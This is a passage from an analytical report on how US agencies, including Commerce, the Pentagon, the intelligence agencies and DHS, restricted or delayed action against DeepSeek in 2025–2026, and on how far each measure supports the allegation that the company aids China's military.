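Luck compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles". Companies can reappear under new names and find new suppliers, so the list soon becomes less useful if nobody updates it. He thought the gap was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool".

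These criticisms apply more strongly to the obscure companies in the queue than to DeepSeek. One of Reuters' sources said that listing lesser-known firms was even more important, because American suppliers may not know what those firms do. Hardly any supplier could be unaware of DeepSeek by 2026, so listing it would give them little new information. It would still replace their own judgement about the company with a legal requirement.

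The American case for restraint rests largely on China's dominance of rare earths, which American defence, car and chip companies need. China can retaliate by restricting supply. If listing DeepSeek would add little to the existing chip controls, the administration could reasonably decide that it was not worth risking the truce. It is harder to defend delaying all the pending listings, because they included a supplier of parts for Russian drones, which is a more immediate danger than an AI company whose models anyone can download.

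China objected to the Entity List itself. On 17 June 2026 Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that Beijing had consistently opposed Washington stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and urged it to stop politicising trade and technology. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, also quoted Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University. Hu called the reported delay "a positive signal" when relations had begun to stabilise, and argued that export controls push Chinese companies to develop their own technology faster. In the remarks Global Times reported, neither Lin nor Hu answered the claim that DeepSeek supports the military.

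### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

The Pentagon has its own list, which bears more directly on the State Department's allegation. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to name "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The definition covers not only companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, but also those affiliated with it and those that contribute to the defence industry through military-civil fusion, according to the law firm WilmerHale's guide to the update, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

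The Pentagon's list began as a way to shame companies publicly, but Congress has since attached penalties to it. From 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend procurement contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy their goods or services through other suppliers, except for components. Unlike the Entity List, the Pentagon's list does not stop American companies from selling to the companies on it.

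On 18 December 2025, nine Republican chairmen of congressional committees and subcommittees asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to add DeepSeek and 16 other companies to a Pentagon list. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar, Crawford Lead Letter Asking Pentagon to List Deepseek, Gotion* (2025) said that listing them would make clear that they "work with the Chinese military".

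The letter offered little new evidence that this was true of DeepSeek. Its only evidence about the military was the State Department official's interview with Reuters. The rest concerned the police. Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025) wrote that DeepSeek's models were being built into video surveillance that analyses faces, vehicles and crowds, and into tools that draft incident reports and advise officers. For this they relied on the Jamestown Foundation article by Cheung and Lau, which their footnote credits to someone else. Another footnote dates the Reuters interview to October 2025 instead of June. Readers could take the misdated interview for a second, independent source, but the chairmen were repeating the executive branch's own allegation back to it.

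On 7 October, about three weeks before the truce, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress in a letter that the Pentagon had concluded that Alibaba and Baidu, two of DeepSeek's larger competitors, belonged on the list, along with the carmaker BYD. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reported the letter. In February 2026 the Pentagon posted a new list that included all three companies and withdrew it minutes later without explanation, according to Fortune (2026).

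The final version came out on 8 June 2026, a few weeks after Trump met Xi in Beijing and eight days before Reuters reported the delay at Commerce. It added 65 organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, but not DeepSeek, the company that the State Department had accused most openly. The additions included five of the 17 companies in the chairmen's letter: Unitree, WuXi AppTec, RoboSense, BOE and Tianma. The Pentagon had listed Tencent in January 2025, so it had now formally designated three of China's most prominent AI companies (Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent) as Chinese military companies.

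DeepSeek's absence from the list does not mean the Pentagon had cleared it. The law covers only companies that operate in the United States, and the department removed ten organisations in June because it found that they did not. DeepSeek offers its app to Americans, but officials may have doubted that this counted as operating there. They may also have wanted stronger evidence. A listed company can sue, so the Pentagon may have to defend a listing in court, which an official speaking anonymously to a reporter does not have to do. In 2021 a federal court blocked an earlier designation of the phone maker Xiaomi because the record did not adequately show ties to the PLA. Courts have since tended to side with the Pentagon, according to WilmerHale, and the drone maker DJI lost its challenge in September 2025.

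The June list also complicates the explanation that the truce delayed everything, because the Pentagon named some of China's largest companies during the truce. Beijing protested but had taken no specific retaliatory measures when WilmerHale published its guide a few days later. An Entity List entry would have been harsher, since it cuts off supplies as soon as BIS publishes it.

Commerce added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had put the department's enforcement under scrutiny. Reuters identified one of them as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Bot Mutiny names all seven, and DeepSeek is not among them. By early December there was no public report that Commerce had published the entry the committee approved in 2025.

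## The legal bans and the distillation advisory, December 2025 to December 2026

While Commerce left the Entity List entry unpublished, Congress and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) restricted what the government itself could use. These measures did not cut off DeepSeek's supplies, so they gave Beijing less reason to retaliate. They also did not require proof that DeepSeek works for a foreign army, because an agency can ban a product by showing that it endangers the agency's own computers.

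### The December 2025 law and the comparison with Anthropic

In December 2025 Congress passed a law aimed at the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). National security systems are the computers and networks the government uses for intelligence, military command and classified work. A Chinese-made model on such a system would be a risk whether or not DeepSeek had dealt with the PLA, so the ban by itself does not support the State Department's allegation.

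Three months later the administration called Anthropic, an American AI developer, a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes how a months-long dispute with the Pentagon over Anthropic's limits on the use of its model Claude ended in a six-month phase-out of the model. The Pentagon had not publicly given DeepSeek the same label, although the State Department had by then twice accused DeepSeek of willingly supporting China's military.

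The contrast is awkward for the administration, but it is weak evidence that the Pentagon thought DeepSeek harmless. The government was using Claude and was in a dispute with Anthropic over terms, whereas DeepSeek had no known Pentagon contract to end. Labelling DeepSeek might still have had some effect, since thousands of defence staff had been using its models through the Ask Sage platform in early 2025. In the Anthropic case, officials were willing to use the label in a disagreement about conditions of use, so its absence is poor evidence of how closely they thought a company worked with a foreign military.

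### The accusation of copying American models

In 2026 several parts of the government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models to build their own. OpenAI and Anthropic had complained of this early in the year, naming DeepSeek among others. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a similar accusation against China in April. The State Department then sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. The department had also made the military allegation, but TechRadar's account of the cable concerns stolen intellectual property.

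The most detailed version came on 8 September 2026, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect civilian government networks. In the title of its announcement, the NSA accused Chinese AI companies of "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns" against American ones. The six companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies' description of the companies' methods as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation".

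Distillation is also an ordinary technique, and DeepSeek used it openly to make six smaller models from its own R1. The agencies objected to companies distilling competitors' models without permission. They alleged that since at least late 2024 the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, over millions of exchanges. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop.

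According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. This makes the accusation easier to check than the State Department's. OpenAI and Anthropic can compare the details with their own records of who queried their models, but no outsider has a list of PLA units that DeepSeek supposedly served.

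The agencies added that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", meaning that officials in Beijing probably knew what the companies were doing. This is not a claim about military ties, since it does not mean that officials ordered or paid for the activity, or that the PLA was the part of the government that knew. The distillation charge, which concerns what DeepSeek took from American companies, is also separate from the State Department's allegation about what it gave to China's armed forces, and either could be true without the other.

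If DeepSeek improved its models by distillation and the PLA uses those models, then the PLA benefits indirectly from American research. That would be a good reason to stop the copying. But the PLA could get this benefit by downloading the open weights, with no help from DeepSeek.

The NSA, which took part in the advisory, belongs to the Defense Department and intercepts foreign communications, so it would be one of the agencies most likely to know if DeepSeek were working for the PLA. The passages of the advisory that reporters quoted contain no such claim. This is only weak evidence against the allegation, since a technical warning about distillation is not an obvious place to reveal intelligence about military contracts.

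Beijing has dismissed the American claims about distillation, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*.

### How the 2018 supply-chain law works

DHS had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek before the advisory came out, though the public did not learn of the order until October. DHS issued the order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces that law to a 2017 directive in which DHS barred agencies from using products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company.

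The 2018 law created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that decides whether a supplier or product is a national security risk. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains the procedure. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier to the council. The council reviews public and non-public information and can recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying the product, or removal, which makes them take out what they already have.

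The recommendation becomes binding only when one of three officials turns it into an order. The homeland security secretary can do so for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military, and the director of national intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A DHS order against DeepSeek therefore does not bind the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies.

The government had held this power for about six and a half years before using it. The director of national intelligence issued the first order, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. It took effect on 11 July 2025, but the director's office did not publish it until September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

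### What DHS ordered

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 after reviewing the council's recommendation and what the notice calls "affiliated evidence". The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from procurement immediately, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also immediately remove DeepSeek's products from their systems or seek an exception. The order does not apply to the agencies' national security systems or to systems that handle the most tightly restricted intelligence.

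Before the order, each civilian agency made its own decision about DeepSeek. The order replaced those decisions with a common rule. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

Companies with government contracts have less freedom. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes a standard contract clause that bars contractors from supplying a prohibited product or using one in carrying out the contract. Where the clause applies, a consulting firm could break it by using a DeepSeek model to prepare a report for an agency, even if it never sold the agency any software.

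The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This goes further than most of the 2025 bans, and it matters because DeepSeek's weights are open. An American company can build an office assistant on R1, run it on American servers and sell it under its own name. An agency that had only blocked DeepSeek's website would not notice. The wording clearly covers such a product. Taken literally, it might also cover a program written with DeepSeek's help, even if it doesn't run a DeepSeek model. Agencies would struggle to identify such programs because suppliers may not know whether DeepSeek was used.

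The removal rule could also affect the government's own research. In 2025 the Energy Department allowed its national laboratories to study DeepSeek under conditions, and the Commerce Department's testing centre evaluated three DeepSeek models. Both are civilian departments, so they may now need permission to keep the models on their systems.

To get an exception, an agency must apply in writing with a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function, and describe other ways to reduce the risk. CISA decides whether to grant the exception. In the meantime, DHS encouraged agencies to monitor their network traffic, add controls on data leaving their systems and flag unusual activity.

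### The late publication

According to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), the order's cover gives 24 July 2026 as its original release date, but DHS filed the notice on 19 October and the Federal Register published it the next day. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter earlier, to 26 June. On either date, the order was in force for months before the public could read it.

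The delay makes the exception window confusing. Agencies have to apply "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", according to the text Bot Mutiny quotes. Sixty days from 24 July ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, and the notice does not specify how to count them. The delay may not have hurt the agencies if DHS sent them the order in July. It is a bigger problem for any contractor who first heard of the order in October and whose customer might have wanted an exception.

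The Acronis order suggests that the delay in publishing the DeepSeek notice was routine, though DHS may have held it back to avoid upsetting Beijing, as Commerce did with the Entity List entry. The government took about ten weeks to publish the Acronis order, which targeted a Swiss company and put no trade truce at risk, compared with twelve and a half weeks for DeepSeek. DHS also published the DeepSeek notice less than a month before Trump was due to meet Xi, which would have been an odd time to choose if diplomacy had been the main concern.

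### The risks that DHS cited

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". The order's summary of risks includes the following:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives government cyber and intelligence bodies extensive authority to get into private companies' infrastructure.
- People who create accounts on DeepSeek's hosted service give it personal information, and the service may track them and "digitally fingerprint" them, which means recognising a user from the characteristics of their device.
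- Prompts from government staff or contractors may carry sensitive data to China. Alone or combined with public data, this "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".
- The models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws.
- DeepSeek's iPhone app has "multiple critical vulnerabilities", according to outside security research.

Its footnotes cite DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure.

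Most of these risks were already concerns in early 2025, though stated less formally. They come from the hosted service or the app, and do not arise when an American company runs the model on its own servers. Only the warning about malware and other flaws in the models could justify removing third-party products that run the model this way, and DHS said only that the models "may" contain such flaws. Commerce's finding that agents built on R1-0528 were unusually easy to hijack would have been a stronger argument, because that weakness remains wherever the model runs.

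Johnson observes that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to other Chinese models and to American ones. The location of its servers and the reach of Chinese law distinguish DeepSeek from an American service but not from Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which the order does not name.

### What the order leaves out

The risk summary calls DeepSeek a foreign, "privately-owned" company based in China. That description does not contradict the State Department, since a private company can work for an army. But in the long passages that Bot Mutiny and Johnson quote, DHS does not allege that DeepSeek helps the PLA or that the PLA uses its models. DHS based its case on what Chinese officials could demand from such a company, and did not argue that DeepSeek was eager to help them.

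DHS was also more cautious about user data. In June 2025 the State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus. A year later DHS wrote only that prompts "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" and that Chinese law permits access. A public statement that DeepSeek was handing over the data would have been the strongest reason for the ban, if DHS had been able to make one.

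This omission is more significant than those in the 2025 emails and memos, because Mullin was giving formal reasons for excluding a supplier, and a record of willingly helping Chinese intelligence would have strengthened them. It still does not refute the allegation, since the council can consider secret information and DHS may have left some out because the public evidence was enough to support the order. For readers who cannot see that information, the order is good evidence that the government does not trust DeepSeek with its data, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA.

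### China's reply and the Shenzhen meeting

On 20 October Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' legitimate rights and interests. The ministry had said much the same about the Entity List in June. In the remarks Chan reported, Mao did not discuss where DeepSeek keeps its data or whether Chinese agencies can get it. The week before, Beijing had announced plans to restrict exports of certain advanced AI models, which also slightly weakened its objection to politicising technology.

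Mao gave the reply, though Fortune's headline on Chan's story attributes it to DeepSeek. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an agreement could limit what the PLA does with a model like DeepSeek's, but it would not settle whether the company had helped the PLA use it.
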